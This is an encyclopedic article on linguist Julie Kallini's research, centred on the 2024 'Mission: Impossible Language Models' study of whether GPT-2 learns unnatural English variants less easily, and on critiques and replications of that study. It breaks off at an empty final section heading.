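# Julie Kallini and her research on how language models learn language

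## Education, early linguistics papers and doctoral work at Stanford

Julie Kallini is a doctoral student at Stanford University who works on natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. Her best-known work is *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), which she wrote with Isabel Papadimitriou, Richard Futrell, Kyle Mahowald and Christopher Potts. They trained small language models on English and on versions of English with deliberately unnatural word orders and rules, and the models had more trouble with the unnatural versions. The paper won a Best Paper Award at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, one of the main conferences in the field. Much of her work since then is about how language models divide text into units.

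A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from what precedes it. After "She poured the coffee into the", a decent model might give "cup" a probability of one half, "mug" one fifth and "although" almost nothing. The model learns to make these predictions through training. According to Quanta Magazine's *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn?* (2025), researchers start with a neural network, a web of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength, and set those strengths at random. At this stage the model produces nonsense. The researchers then feed it large amounts of text. At each step, the training program compares the model's prediction with the word that came next and adjusts the connections slightly to improve later predictions. After enough adjustments, the model writes fluently, although nobody has told it what a noun or a sentence is. Linguists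 disagree about whether they can learn anything from a system trained this way. Kallini had a background in both linguistics and computer science when she took up the question.

### Princeton and the study of coordination

Kallini studied computer science at Princeton University, with a minor in linguistics, and graduated summa cum laude with a Bachelor of Science in Engineering, according to TWIML's *Julie Kallini*, an undated biography on a machine-learning podcast's site. The Org's *Julie Kallini*, an entry in an online staff directory, lists several teaching assistant posts at Princeton, including head assistant for a course on machine translation. She wrote her senior thesis, *A Corpus-based Analysis of Two-termed Coordination* (2021), under her adviser, Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist who helped build WordNet, a large database that organises English words by meaning. The thesis won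 the Outstanding Senior Thesis Prize, according to Underline's *Julie Kallini*, her speaker page on a site that hosts conference talks.

Coordination joins two or more words or phrases with a word such as "and" or "or". Its interest as a thesis topic depends on the notion of a constituent, a group of words that acts as one unit in a sentence. In "The old man fed the stray cat", the words "the stray cat" form a constituent because a speaker can replace them all with "it" or ask about them with "what". The words "fed the stray" are also next to each other, but no such replacement works for them, so they are not a constituent. A constituent's category usually comes from its most important word. "The stray cat" is a noun phrase, "in the garden" a prepositional phrase and "very proud of it" an adjective phrase.

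Coordination normally joins constituents, and linguists have often used it as a test for them. It is harder to say which constituents can be joined. *Investigating Generalization of Unlike Coordination in Language Models via Filtered-Corpus Training* (Luo, 2026) describes a common view that the two sides must belong to the same category, such as two noun phrases ("tea and biscuits") or two verb phrases ("sang and danced all night"). English has many exceptions. "Pat is a Republican and proud of it", a stock example, joins a noun phrase to an adjective phrase, and "She answered quietly and with some embarrassment" joins an adverb phrase to a prepositional phrase. Yet not every combination works, since "She ate soup and quickly" sounds wrong to most speakers. There should be a rule that allows some mixed categories and excludes others, but linguists have not agreed on it.

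Kallini and her adviser, Fellbaum, studied these mixed cases in *A Corpus-based Syntactic Analysis of Two-termed Unlike Coordination* (2021), published the same year as the thesis. The paper examines coordinations with exactly two members, or conjuncts, where each conjunct is a proper constituent but the two differ in category. Kallini and Fellbaum drew their examples from collections of real text, whereas much of the older debate rests on sentences that linguists made up and judged themselves. Their main source was the Corpus of Contemporary American English (COCA), which holds about a billion words of speech, fiction, journalism and academic prose. They also used the Penn Treebank, a much smaller collection of mostly newspaper articles in which annotators have marked every sentence's phrases and their categories. COCA's size makes rare constructions easier to find, while the Treebank's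 hand annotation leaves less doubt about where each phrase begins and ends.

Kallini and Fellbaum analysed which categories of phrase can occur together in these coordinations, and found that the first and second conjuncts have different properties. They took this as support for an "antisymmetric" view of coordination, in which "and" forms a unit with the second conjunct, and the first conjunct attaches to that unit from higher up in the structure. Because the two conjuncts occupy different positions, there is no reason to expect the same phrases to fit both. On a symmetric view, by contrast, the conjuncts are equals on either side of "and".

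Linguists have long discussed an example of this kind of difference: "You can depend on my assistant and that he will be on time." The second conjunct, "that he will be on time", could not follow "depend on" by itself. The conjuncts also cannot change places, since "You can depend on that he will be on time and my assistant" is ungrammatical. The preposition "on" seems to restrict only the conjunct next to it.

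A corpus shows what people write and say, which is a useful check on a linguist's intuitions. But a gap in the corpus does not prove that a combination is ungrammatical, and a difference between the two positions need not come from grammar. English speakers tend to put short, simple phrases before long ones, and that habit alone would push clauses towards the second position, even if the underlying structure were flat. The result fits the antisymmetric view better than a strictly symmetric one, but other explanations remain possible.

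Luo's master's thesis at the University of Washington has since applied filtered-corpus training to the construction. In this method, a researcher removes a construction from the training text and then tests whether the trained language model can still handle it. Kallini and her co-authors took a closely related approach in 2024, when they altered the training text and examined what the models learned from it.

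### Meta, and the senses of "make"

After Princeton, Kallini joined Facebook (now Meta) as a software engineer and worked on machine learning for advertisements. According to The Org, a directory, this was "privacy-aware" advertising, and from February 2022 she also taught applied machine learning for Uplimit, an online education company, where her students built models in Python. The Org is the only source for these details.

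In September 2022, Kallini and Fellbaum published another paper together, *Computational Approaches for Understanding Semantic Constraints on Two-termed Coordination Structures*, in the proceedings of a conference in Brno. It studies how meaning limits which words people join with "and" or "or". For example, "apples and texting gloves" is grammatical, but hardly anyone would say it. Nouns that people join this way tend to be related in ways that WordNet records. They may be synonyms, opposites, or two kinds of the same thing, as apples and oranges are both fruit.

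Their next paper, *What to Make of make?* (2023), used that regularity as a measuring tool. Programs that process text often have to decide which sense of a word a writer intended, and common verbs such as "make", "have" and "get" are the hardest. In "make dinner", the verb has its full meaning, since somebody produces a dinner. In "make a request", it is what linguists call a light verb, because the noun carries nearly all the meaning and the phrase amounts to "request". WordNet lists dozens of senses for such verbs, many of them hard to tell apart, and earlier attempts to merge them had produced inventories that overlap only partly.

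Kallini and Fellbaum used the objects of the verb "make" to distinguish its senses. They extracted these nouns from several large corpora with grammatical annotation and represented each one by its Word2Vec vector, a list of numbers computed from the words that tend to occur around it, so that nouns with similar surroundings get similar vectors. Then they grouped the vectors into clusters. If the method works, each cluster should match one sense of "make", with "dinner", "soup" and "bread" in one cluster and "request", "demand" and "suggestion" in another. For each cluster, they read the words nearest its centre and a random sample of the rest, and judged that the clusters gave a plausible division of the verb's senses.

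Such judgements can easily be too generous, so Kallini and Fellbaum added a check based on coordination. People should join two nouns with "and" more often if the nouns belong to the same sense of "make" than if they belong to different senses. Nouns from different clusters were indeed less likely to be joined this way. Kallini and Fellbaum describe this measure of similarity as independent of the vectors that produced the clusters. It is only partly independent, because Word2Vec learns from neighbouring words, including nouns joined by "and". Still, the test could have failed, so the result is some evidence for the clusters. The resulting sense inventory is compatible with WordNet's and much shorter. The paper covers only "make", as a proof of concept, and leaves open how well the procedure would work for "have" or "get".

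### Stanford

Kallini began her doctorate in computer science at Stanford in August 2023. Her advisers are Christopher Potts, a professor of linguistics who works on meaning and on neural networks, and Dan Jurafsky, a linguist and computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on speech and language processing. According to TWIML, she has received the National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship, which goes to students early in their graduate training, and two Stanford fellowships, the School of Engineering Graduate Fellowship and the EDGE Fellowship.

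The 2024 study was her first project at Stanford. Potts thought it was too ambitious for a new student, but she persuaded him. "Julie was pretty relentless," he told Quanta Magazine. In *Curriculum Vitae*, Potts (2025) lists two more papers with her as of November 2025. One is on a more efficient model that works on bytes, and the other, also written with Jurafsky, is on the vocabulary that languages share inside a multilingual model.

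Kallini's TWIML biography describes her as a second-year student, which dates it to the 2024–25 academic year, given her start in August 2023. A Stanford page showing Potts's courses for 2026–27 still lists her among his doctoral students; that would be her fourth year. She has also renewed her connection with her former employer, Meta. *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (Kallini, Pagnoni et al., 2026) lists her affiliations as Stanford and FAIR, Meta's laboratory for fundamental AI research.

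The same biography lists her interests as computational linguistics and cognitive science, tokenization, and model architecture (the internal design of a model). Tokenization splits text into tokens, the units a language model works on instead of letters or words. A token is often a whole word but may be part of one: "unhappiness" might reach the model as "un", "happi" and "ness". A component called the tokenizer splits the text before the model receives it, using a fixed vocabulary that its designers usually derive from a large sample of text.

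One common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbours that occurs most often. In the sample "low low lower", the letters "l" and "o" occur together three times, and no pair is more frequent, so the first merge creates "lo". "Lo" comes before "w" three times, so the second merge creates "low". If the designers stop there, the tokenizer will cut "lower" into "low", "e" and "r", and "slow", a word absent from the sample, into "s" and "low". Real vocabularies come from many thousands of merges. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model whose small version served as the pattern for the 2024 experiments, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 entries.

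The model receives each token as an arbitrary number, and nothing in the number for "low" indicates that the word contains an "o". This is one reason models have had trouble with spelling. Kallini and colleagues list several other weaknesses of tokens, including sensitivity to noisy input and unequal treatment of languages.

The cognitive side of her interests centers on inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner acquire some patterns more readily than others from the same data. Every learner needs one, because any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. Suppose someone learning how English forms questions has seen only short pairs such as "The dog is hungry" and "Is the dog hungry?" One rule that fits is to move the first "is" to the front. Another is to find the whole subject phrase and move the "is" that follows it. The two rules give the same results on short sentences.

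The two rules give different results for "The dog that is barking is hungry". The first yields "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", which is ungrammatical. The second treats "the dog that is barking" as a single unit, moves the "is" that follows it, and yields "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" A learner who has met only the short sentences has no evidence favoring either rule, so its choice on the long one must come from its inductive bias. In a language model, that bias can come from the architecture, the training procedure or the tokenizer. Researchers can change each of these and train the model again, which they can't do with a child.

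## Mission: Impossible Language Models, the 2024 study

Linguists call a language impossible if no human could acquire it as a native language. Nobody can observe such a language in use, so linguists infer what is impossible from patterns missing from the world's languages and from experiments in which people try to learn invented rules. The usual example is a rule that counts words, such as "put the word for *not* after the third word of the sentence." Such a rule is easy to state, but no known language seems to have one like it. The linguist Noam Chomsky explains the absence of such rules by proposing that humans have an innate mental system for language. In his view, this system builds sentences from phrases nested inside other phrases and can't handle a rule that ignores phrases and counts words.

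Some evidence comes from human learners. *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously* (Mitchell and Bowers, 2020) describes a 1993 experiment with Epun, an invented language that mixes natural and unnatural rules. Neither a man with an exceptional gift for languages nor a group of ordinary adults could master its rule for marking emphasis on the third word. In a 2003 experiment, German speakers did learn an unnatural rule, which placed negation after the third word in altered versions of Italian and Japanese. But they responded faster to natural rules, and activity in Broca's area, a brain region important for language, correlated with learning only for the natural rules. Adults can evidently learn some "impossible" rules, perhaps as they would a puzzle. The stronger claim is about children learning a first language, which researchers can't test directly because it would be unethical to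 raise a child on an invented language.

Chomsky thinks language models fail as models of human learning because they don't share human limits on which languages can be learned. In *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (2023), Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull wrote that these programs "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility." If that is true, a model's success with English is not evidence of how people learn English, because the model would have done just as well with a language no child could learn. Moro, Greco and Cappa likewise wrote in *Large languages, impossible languages and human brains* (2023) that language models have no equivalent of impossible languages. In a letter to Nature, *Three reasons why AI doesn't model human language* (2024), Bolhuis, Crain, Fong and Moro went further, suggesting that models might produce impossible languages even better than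 natural ones. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues held to the position in *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025).

In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) point out that these critics cited only one experiment, by Mitchell and Bowers. It used an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a text word by word and carries a running summary forward. Mitchell and Bowers trained copies of the network on about 90 million words of Wikipedia, either unaltered or changed in one of three ways. Each change began at a random, marked point in the sentence. In one version they reversed the order of the words after the marker, so that "The man whose dog barks likes apples" could become "The man whose dog", then the marker, then "apples likes barks". In another they repeated a random word 23 times before the sentence resumed. In the third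 they replaced every later word with a different one, following a fixed random list.

Mitchell and Bowers then tested whether the network gave the correct singular or plural verb a higher probability than the wrong one. It did so 79.3% of the time on both ordinary and reversed English, 73.2% with repeated words and 75.6% with replaced words. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Mitchell and Bowers concluded that the network had no bias towards the grammars found in human languages.

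That is weak evidence for a claim about all language models. The test covers one piece of grammar at the end of training, so it can't show whether one language took longer to learn than another. The score with repeated words was also six points lower than for English, and a real difference of that size could easily have gone unnoticed with only a few training runs. According to Quanta Magazine, Kallini had another reason to revisit the claim, which was that nobody had tested it on transformers. Today's leading models are transformers, a newer kind of network in which the processing of each token can draw directly on all the tokens before it.

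### Turning English into impossible languages

Kallini and her co-authors created their impossible languages by altering English, since a language invented from scratch would differ from it in too many ways at once. They took English text from BabyLM, a collection of about 100 million words meant to approximate what an English-speaking child is exposed to. They wrote a rule for each new language and applied it to every sentence. This produced twelve impossible languages in three families, and each family had a control that was English or very close to it.

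The shuffle family rearranges tokens, and its control, NoShuffle, is unaltered English. NondeterministicShuffle puts every sentence in a fresh random order. DeterministicShuffle uses one fixed order for each sentence length, so all nine-token sentences are scrambled the same way. It has three versions, each with different scramblings. LocalShuffle reorders tokens within windows of three, five or ten. EvenOddShuffle takes every second token, starting with the first, and then the ones it skipped.

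The three languages in the reverse family each insert a marker, R, at a random point in the sentence. NoReverse, the control, changes nothing else. PartialReverse reverses what follows the marker, as Mitchell and Bowers had done, and FullReverse reverses the whole sentence. The marker is in the same place in all three versions, so its unpredictability affects them equally.

The sentence "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." illustrates the models' input. The GPT-2 tokenizer splits "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf", so the whole sentence has nine tokens, including the full stop.

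| Language | Result |
|---|---|
| DeterministicShuffle (one version) | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
| LocalShuffle, windows of three | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| EvenOddShuffle | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
| PartialReverse | He cleans his very messy books R . lf he |
| FullReverse | . lf he R books messy very his cleans He |

The hop family is much closer to English and was the one that interested the team most, because it contains a counting rule of the kind linguists discuss. It leaves word order alone and changes only how a present-tense verb shows whether its subject is singular or plural. The verb loses its ending, so "cleans" becomes "clean", and a separate marker carries the information instead: S for singular, P for plural. The three versions differ only in where the marker goes:

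- NoHop, the control, has it right after the verb: "He clean S his very messy bookshelf."
- TokenHop has it four tokens later: "He clean his very messy books S helf."
- WordHop has it four words later, skipping punctuation: "He clean his very messy bookshelf S."

In TokenHop, the marker lands inside "bookshelf", because the fourth token after the verb is only the first part of that word.

All but one of the twelve rules are reversible, meaning that someone who knew the rule could recover the English sentence. The altered text therefore holds exactly as much information as the original, and an ideal predictor would do equally well on both, as Futrell told Quanta Magazine. If a real model does worse on the altered text, the cause must be something about how the model learns. The exception is NondeterministicShuffle, which shuffles tokens at random. Nine different tokens can be arranged in 362,880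 orders, and no learner, human or machine, can predict which one will come up, so that language is little use as a test of Chomsky's claim.

### Training the models

The team trained GPT-2 small from scratch on each of twelve impossible languages and three controls. They repeated this with five random seeds, which set the starting strengths of the connections and the order of the training data, to distinguish real differences from chance. This produced 75 models, each of which took about a day to train. Each model trained for 3,000 steps, enough for ten to twelve passes through its corpus. Kallini and colleagues tested the models at intervals during training because two models can reach similar final results after learning at very different speeds.

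They trained a second set of models without positional encodings, the numbers that give a transformer each token's position in the text. These numbers could make counting artificially easy or hard. Without them, a model gets information about order only indirectly, by predicting each token from the ones before it. The results from the second set supported the main findings. The team also varied how quickly the size of the training adjustments increased at the start, and the ranking of the languages stayed the same.

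### Perplexity across the twelve languages

The first experiment measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between at each token. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20, and one that always gave it a probability of 100% would have a perplexity of 1. For each language, the team applied the language's rule to 10,000 sentences that were not in the training data and averaged the models' perplexities on them.

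Clear differences appeared after about 500 training steps. Among the shuffles, NondeterministicShuffle had the highest perplexity, followed by the three DeterministicShuffle languages and then LocalShuffle, where smaller windows gave lower perplexity. EvenOddShuffle and LocalShuffle with a window of three came closest to English, which had the lowest perplexity throughout training. Each model trained on a DeterministicShuffle language had a lower perplexity on that language than on the other two, so it learned something about its own scrambling. Part of this may come from the corpus, because if many sentences have the same length, similar words will often land in the same position, and a model can learn that without working out the order of the sentence.

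The two reversed languages came much closer to their control, and PartialReverse did slightly better than FullReverse. In the hop family, the control again had the lowest perplexity, but the differences were very small. One would expect small differences even if the models had real trouble with the counting rule, because perplexity averages over all the tokens in a sentence, and perhaps only one or two of them are verb markers.

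### Surprisal at the verb marker

The second experiment therefore looked only at the marker. It used surprisal, which measures how unexpected a token was, given the tokens before it:

surprisal(wᵢ) = −log₂ p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to token wᵢ, given the tokens before it. A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal, so the two experiments measure the same thing on different scales. Psycholinguists also use surprisal, because people tend to have more difficulty with high-surprisal words.

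One test averaged the surprisal of the markers where they belong. The other measured the difference in surprisal between each marker and the token that would come next if the marker were missing. In NoHop, for example, "He clean" should continue with S, so a model that has learned the rule will assign a low surprisal to S and a high one to "his".

NoHop, the control, did best on both tests throughout training. Its markers had the lowest surprisal, and surprisal rose the most when they were left out. TokenHop generally came second and WordHop third, though both models did learn to expect the markers four places after the verb.

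TokenHop was easier for the models than WordHop because they work with tokens. For TokenHop, a model has to keep track of four positions. For WordHop, it also has to learn that "books", "he" and "lf" make one word and that a comma makes none, which the tokens' numbers don't show directly. A human learner would surely find TokenHop stranger, since its marker can appear in the middle of a word. The models' advantage on TokenHop comes from the tokenizer, and Kallini and her co-authors warn that researchers need to control for this before they generalise to humans.

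### Where the models track agreement

The surprisal tests show that the models learned the counting rules to some degree, but not how they did so. For the third experiment, Kallini and colleagues used an interchange intervention, which copies part of a model's internal state from one sentence to another.

GPT-2 small processes text in twelve layers, each of which computes a list of numbers for every token and passes them to the next. Suppose a researcher gives the model "The boy clean", for which it should predict the marker S, and "The boys clean", for which it should predict P. The researcher then runs the singular text again, but replaces the model's numbers at one layer and token with those from the plural text. If the model now gives P a higher probability than S, those numbers carried the information that the subject was plural. If the prediction stays the same, the information was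 somewhere else, or the model had not learned to use it. Repeating this for every layer and token shows how the information moves through the model.

The subject's number took the same route through the models in all three hop languages. Up to about the third layer, swapping the numbers at the subject changed the prediction. In later layers, the swap worked at the last token before the marker. So the models first store the number at the subject and then move it to the token before the marker, whether the marker comes right after the verb or four places later. In NoHop, the swap worked nearly 100% of the time by about 1,500 steps, earlier than in the other two languages.

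Kallini and her co-authors describe this as a natural solution to an unnatural pattern. The result can also be read less favourably. Mitchell and Bowers had found that the same connections in their network handled natural and unnatural structures, and they took this overlap as a sign that the network was unlike a human learner. In the 2003 brain-imaging experiment, activity in Broca's area differed between natural and unnatural rules. By that standard, a model that handles WordHop the same way as NoHop, though later in training, doesn't look especially human.

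A smaller test also found little difference between the hop and reverse languages and their controls. The team trained simple classifiers to recognise noun phrases, verb phrases and other constituents from the models' internal representations, and compared their accuracy. The main exception was PartialReverse in the models without positional encodings, where accuracy was clearly lower for the first 2,000 training steps.

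The experiments contradict the claim as Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull worded it, because GPT-2 small does not learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". They do not rule out the weaker claim that a language model can learn rules no child could. The hop models did learn to count to four, though less well than they learned the control.

### Information locality and the limits of the study

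GPT-2 has no grammar built in, and Kallini and her co-authors believe its advantage on English comes from information locality, the tendency of parts of a text that predict each other to be close together. In the bookshelf sentence, "very" makes an adjective likely, and the adjective is the next word. A language model picks up a bias toward such text from its training in next-token prediction. Some linguists think human language has the same property because people process speech as it arrives and can connect two words more easily when little comes between them.

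The perplexities mostly fit the locality explanation. In the LocalShuffle languages, wider windows scattered related words further and made the text harder to learn. Reversal leaves every token beside its old neighbours, and the reversed languages were nearly as easy as their control. EvenOddShuffle fits less well. In the bookshelf sentence, it moves "He" and "cleans" from adjacent positions to five places apart, yet it was one of the easiest shuffles. However, it also brings together tokens that were two apart, so some local information survives, and the average BabyLM sentence has only about ten words, which limits how far tokens can move. None of the three experiments isolates locality from the other things the rules change, so the explanation remains a plausible hypothesis.

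If the hypothesis is right, a learner can favour natural languages over many unnatural ones without any mechanism specific to grammar. People could still have limits that the models lack, of the kind Chomsky proposed.

The team tested only one architecture, because training many models on every language is expensive, and they altered only English. They suggest starting from other languages and making more changes to word forms, which vary relatively little in English. They don't define an impossible language, because linguists have not agreed on a definition. They write that anyone who thinks their twelve languages are poor examples should propose better ones to test. They caution against drawing direct conclusions about human learning, because models and people learn in fundamentally different ways. Kallini and her colleagues have put the trained models online for others to use.

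### The award and the response

The study was one of seven papers to win a Best Paper Award at the August 2024 ACL meeting in Bangkok. In *ACL 2024 Sharing*, a talk given at Tsinghua University about the conference, Liu (2024) lists the winners and reports that the main programme had 940 papers.

Kallini told Quanta Magazine that many of her fellow computer scientists at Stanford had expected the opposite result. "Lots of people were betting that the transformer can just learn anything," she said. Adele Goldberg, a linguist at Princeton, called the paper "absolutely timely and important", and Ryan Nefdt, a philosopher of cognitive science at the University of Cape Town, liked how many new questions it raised. Tal Linzen, a computational linguist at New York University, was more guarded about language models in general, saying that even when they behave like humans, "they might be doing it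 for very different reasons."

Potts described a planned follow-up to look for changes to a network's design that make it worse at impossible languages. Researchers usually judge a design by how well it learns real ones. The follow-up would also use a suggestion from Tim Hunter, a linguist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who is sympathetic to Chomsky's approach and was glad to see someone test the claim directly. Hunter proposed comparing WordHop with a new artificial language that is more like real ones but that he expected to be harder for the models. In *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones* (2025), Hunter argues that a confound undermines the study's most significant comparison.

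## Objections to the study and Kallini's reply

### Hunter on counting and constituents

In the 2024 study, GPT-2 had more trouble learning WordHop, where a singular or plural marker comes four words after the verb, than NoHop, where it comes right after the verb. Hunter doesn't dispute the result, but he thinks it is irrelevant to the debate about counting. WordHop differs from NoHop both in requiring counting and in separating the marker from its verb, so the separation alone could explain the difficulty.

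Linguists have long known that human languages are full of links between words that aren't adjacent. They find it striking that the rules for these links refer to constituents and never to a number of words. Hunter's example is again the English question, in which the auxiliary that follows the whole subject moves to the front. That auxiliary is the third word in "The dog will bark", the sixth in "The dog in the corner will bark", and the eighth in "The dog that will chase the cat will bark", so no fixed word count finds it every time.

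Subject-verb agreement works in a similar way. In "The gift from the men wins", the verb agrees with the second word, and in "The men's gift wins", it agrees with the third. But Kallini and her co-authors made both WordHop and NoHop from English, so both contain the same questions and the same agreement. These features therefore cannot explain a difference between the two languages.

A fair comparison needs a language in which the marker also moves away from the verb, but to a place that depends on constituents. Hunter suggests the end of the phrase that completes the verb, usually its direct object:

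| WordHop | Constituent rule |
|---|---|
| She paint the fence with great S care | She paint the fence S with great care |
| She paint it before the long S winter | She paint it S before the long winter |
| She paint the fence that fell S down | She paint the fence that fell down S |

The constituent rule doesn't always keep the marker closer to the verb. In the last sentence, it puts the marker five words away. An experimenter would still have to match the average distances, or distance would again be a confound, though a weaker one.

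Hunter also sketches a comparison that keeps NoHop but pairs it with a language in which S comes four words after the subject, counting from where "will" would stand. "He always clean S his messy bookshelf" in NoHop becomes "He always clean his messy S bookshelf" in the counting language.

He finds weaknesses in both ideas. Anyone who builds the constituent language in the table must decide where phrases end, and linguists disagree about cases such as "look up the number". In the second comparison, the marker always follows a verb in NoHop but could follow almost any word in the other language, which makes NoHop more predictable for a reason unrelated to constituents.

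The best defence of the 2024 study is the narrow one that the gap between WordHop and NoHop contradicts Chomsky's claim of "equal facility", whatever causes it. The results for shuffled English also don't depend on the hop languages. But Hunter's argument does remove the grounds for saying that GPT-2 shares a human resistance to counting. Kallini and her co-authors' own explanation, information locality, even predicts that models will have trouble with any marker far from its verb. Hunter doesn't predict how a model would do on a fair test.

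### Bowers and Mitchell on the languages that were easy

Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, two of Kallini's co-authors, cited the 2024 study in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025), a long article in Behavioral and Brain Sciences. They took the study, along with several later ones, as evidence that transformers have inductive biases that fit human language. The journal invites commentaries on such articles, and one was by Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at Bristol, and Jeff Mitchell, who together ran the 2020 experiment that Chomsky had relied on.

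Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same results. They count only two of the impossible languages in the 2024 study as hard to learn. One was the random shuffle, which offers nothing to learn. The other was DeterministicShuffle, where the model in effect had to learn a separate random language for each sentence length. GPT-2 learned several others almost as easily as English, including the partly reversed English that Bowers and Mitchell had devised.

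They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which no learning algorithm outperforms the rest on average across all possible problems. Every learner must therefore do badly on something, so they argue that a language model's failure on some strange language is no surprise, but its success on an impossible language refutes the claim that it is an adequate model of human learning.

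Some of this is right. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports GPT-2 perplexities for most of the 2024 languages, and perplexity on fully reversed English was only 1.1% higher than on its control. But the figures don't support a count of two. Perplexity was 30% higher than the control for EvenOddShuffle and 33% higher for WordHop, and the WordHop gap is much larger than the one the 2024 study found.

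The argument from complexity also leaves some results unexplained. LocalShuffle applies one fixed order within each short window, whatever the length of the sentence, yet it became harder to learn as the windows grew. The no-free-lunch theorems guarantee that any learner will fail on some problems, but they don't identify which ones. English could have been harder for GPT-2 than its scrambled versions, and the theorems don't explain why it usually wasn't.

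Bowers and Mitchell add that language models need many orders of magnitude more text than children do. That is true of commercial chatbots, but Kallini's models trained on about as many words as a child hears. They did, however, go through those words at least ten times.

In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their response to the commentaries, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) say that Bowers and Mitchell misdescribe the 2024 study, because every impossible variant was harder for GPT-2 than English. They also point out that participants in the 2003 experiment with altered Italian learned the impossible variant about as accurately and quickly as the real language, so humans may not meet the standard that Bowers and Mitchell set for models. This second argument is only partly convincing, because the participants were adults and their brain activity still differed between natural and impossible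 rules.

### Repeating the experiment in other languages

In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 small on twelve languages from four families. They used translations of the same million or so sentences, so every model received the same content. They compared each language with shuffled and reversed versions of itself. In eleven of the twelve, the real language had the lowest average perplexity at every point they measured. In Italian, swapping neighbouring tokens gave a slightly lower perplexity, but the difference was not significant. Some gaps faded as training went on, especially in French, Italian and Portuguese.

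The models did worse at separating real languages as a group from impossible ones. Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English shuffled in windows of three. A simple classifier given only the perplexities scored 0.75, where 1 would be perfect separation. This test is harsh because perplexity per token also depends on a language's word forms and on how its tokenizer splits them.

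Yang and colleagues then tried subtler changes to English, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese, rearranging only the words inside noun phrases. Some of the resulting orders occur in no known language, as in "She enjoyed books three the fantastically interesting a lot." Perplexity did not distinguish orders that exist from orders that don't. All the rearranged languages had slightly lower perplexity than the originals, probably because a strict order is more predictable than real usage, which has exceptions such as "a beautiful five days".

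Yang and colleagues got a different result from a more targeted test. They showed each model a sentence in its original order and in a rearranged one, and checked whether it gave the higher probability to the order it had trained on. Models trained on the real languages did this more reliably than models trained on the two unattested orders. In English and Chinese, however, they also did better than models trained on orders found in other languages, so some of the advantage may come from the text being unaltered.

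In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) studied languages that are unlikely rather than impossible. Languages that put the verb before its object, like English, overwhelmingly have prepositions, while languages that put the verb last, like Japanese, tend to have postpositions. Xu and colleagues broke five such regularities, one at a time, in 100 million words each of English and Japanese Wikipedia. They trained GPT-2 small and a transformer that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides.

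By the end of training, perplexity was significantly worse for only one of the ten altered languages. Over the whole course of training, real English had an advantage over all five of its variants, but real Japanese had no advantage over its variants. The clearest result came from a test of the altered rule itself, in which models had to prefer the correct word order to the wrong one. Models trained on the real languages were more accurate in all ten comparisons.

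Xu and colleagues see this as evidence about people. Transformers also work well on images and protein sequences, so their biases are unlikely to be specific to language. If transformers still favour common word orders, humans may do so for equally general reasons. But the software that altered the texts made mistakes. For one construction, a little over half of its changes were correct by a human annotator's standard, although many of the errors were minor. Bowers and Mitchell quote Xu and colleagues' warning that these errors might partly or entirely explain the results.

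The strongest contrary evidence comes from Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2026), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*. They trained GPT-2 on nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and on six altered versions of each. The model learned the real language better on average in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, which is about what chance would produce (p = 0.892). Many pairs of learning curves were almost identical. Differences between languages were also much larger than those between a language and its altered versions.

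The total combines results that varied with the type of change. When Ziv and colleagues swapped neighbouring words throughout a sentence, models learned the real language more easily in eight of nine cases. That fell to two of nine when they reversed the whole sentence, and also when they exchanged only the first and third words. Reversal keeps every word beside its old neighbours, and the exchange leaves most of a sentence unchanged, so information locality predicts little difference in either case. Counting only which language was easier to learn gives these near-ties the same weight as a large gap. The study's hop language uses the control that Hunter criticised, with the marker right after the verb, so it can't settle his question either.

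The results still conflict. DeterministicShuffle was much harder to learn than English in the 2024 study, but Ziv and colleagues' version did not stand out in the same way. They list several differences in method that could matter, including the amount of text, the training schedule and the tokenizer, but argue that a real bias should persist despite such choices.

The tokenizer may matter more than they expect. Their tokenizer splits text at spaces, so a shuffle moves whole words. Kallini's could break "bookshelf" into three pieces and scatter them across the sentence, which destroys spelling as well as syntax. Some of the penalty for shuffling in 2024 may therefore have come from broken words. Training models on shuffles that keep each word's pieces together would show how much of it did.

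All these studies used small models. Jia and colleagues took larger models that had already learned from vast amounts of text, and trained them further on the 2024 languages. The figures show how much higher perplexity was than on the matching control:

| Model | WordHop | PartialReverse | DeterministicShuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 32.9% | 9.9% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 13.2% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
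| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 2.2% | 5.5% | 21.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 1.2% | 2.9% | 17.0% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that scale makes impossible languages learnable, which would support Bowers and Mitchell. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest Qwen model has smaller gaps than a Llama model six times its size. The models had also already been trained on English and only had to learn how the new text differed from it, an advantage a child doesn't have. The results show that a capable model can learn a counting rule, but they are poor evidence about which languages a model would learn most easily from scratch.

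### What Kallini and Potts propose

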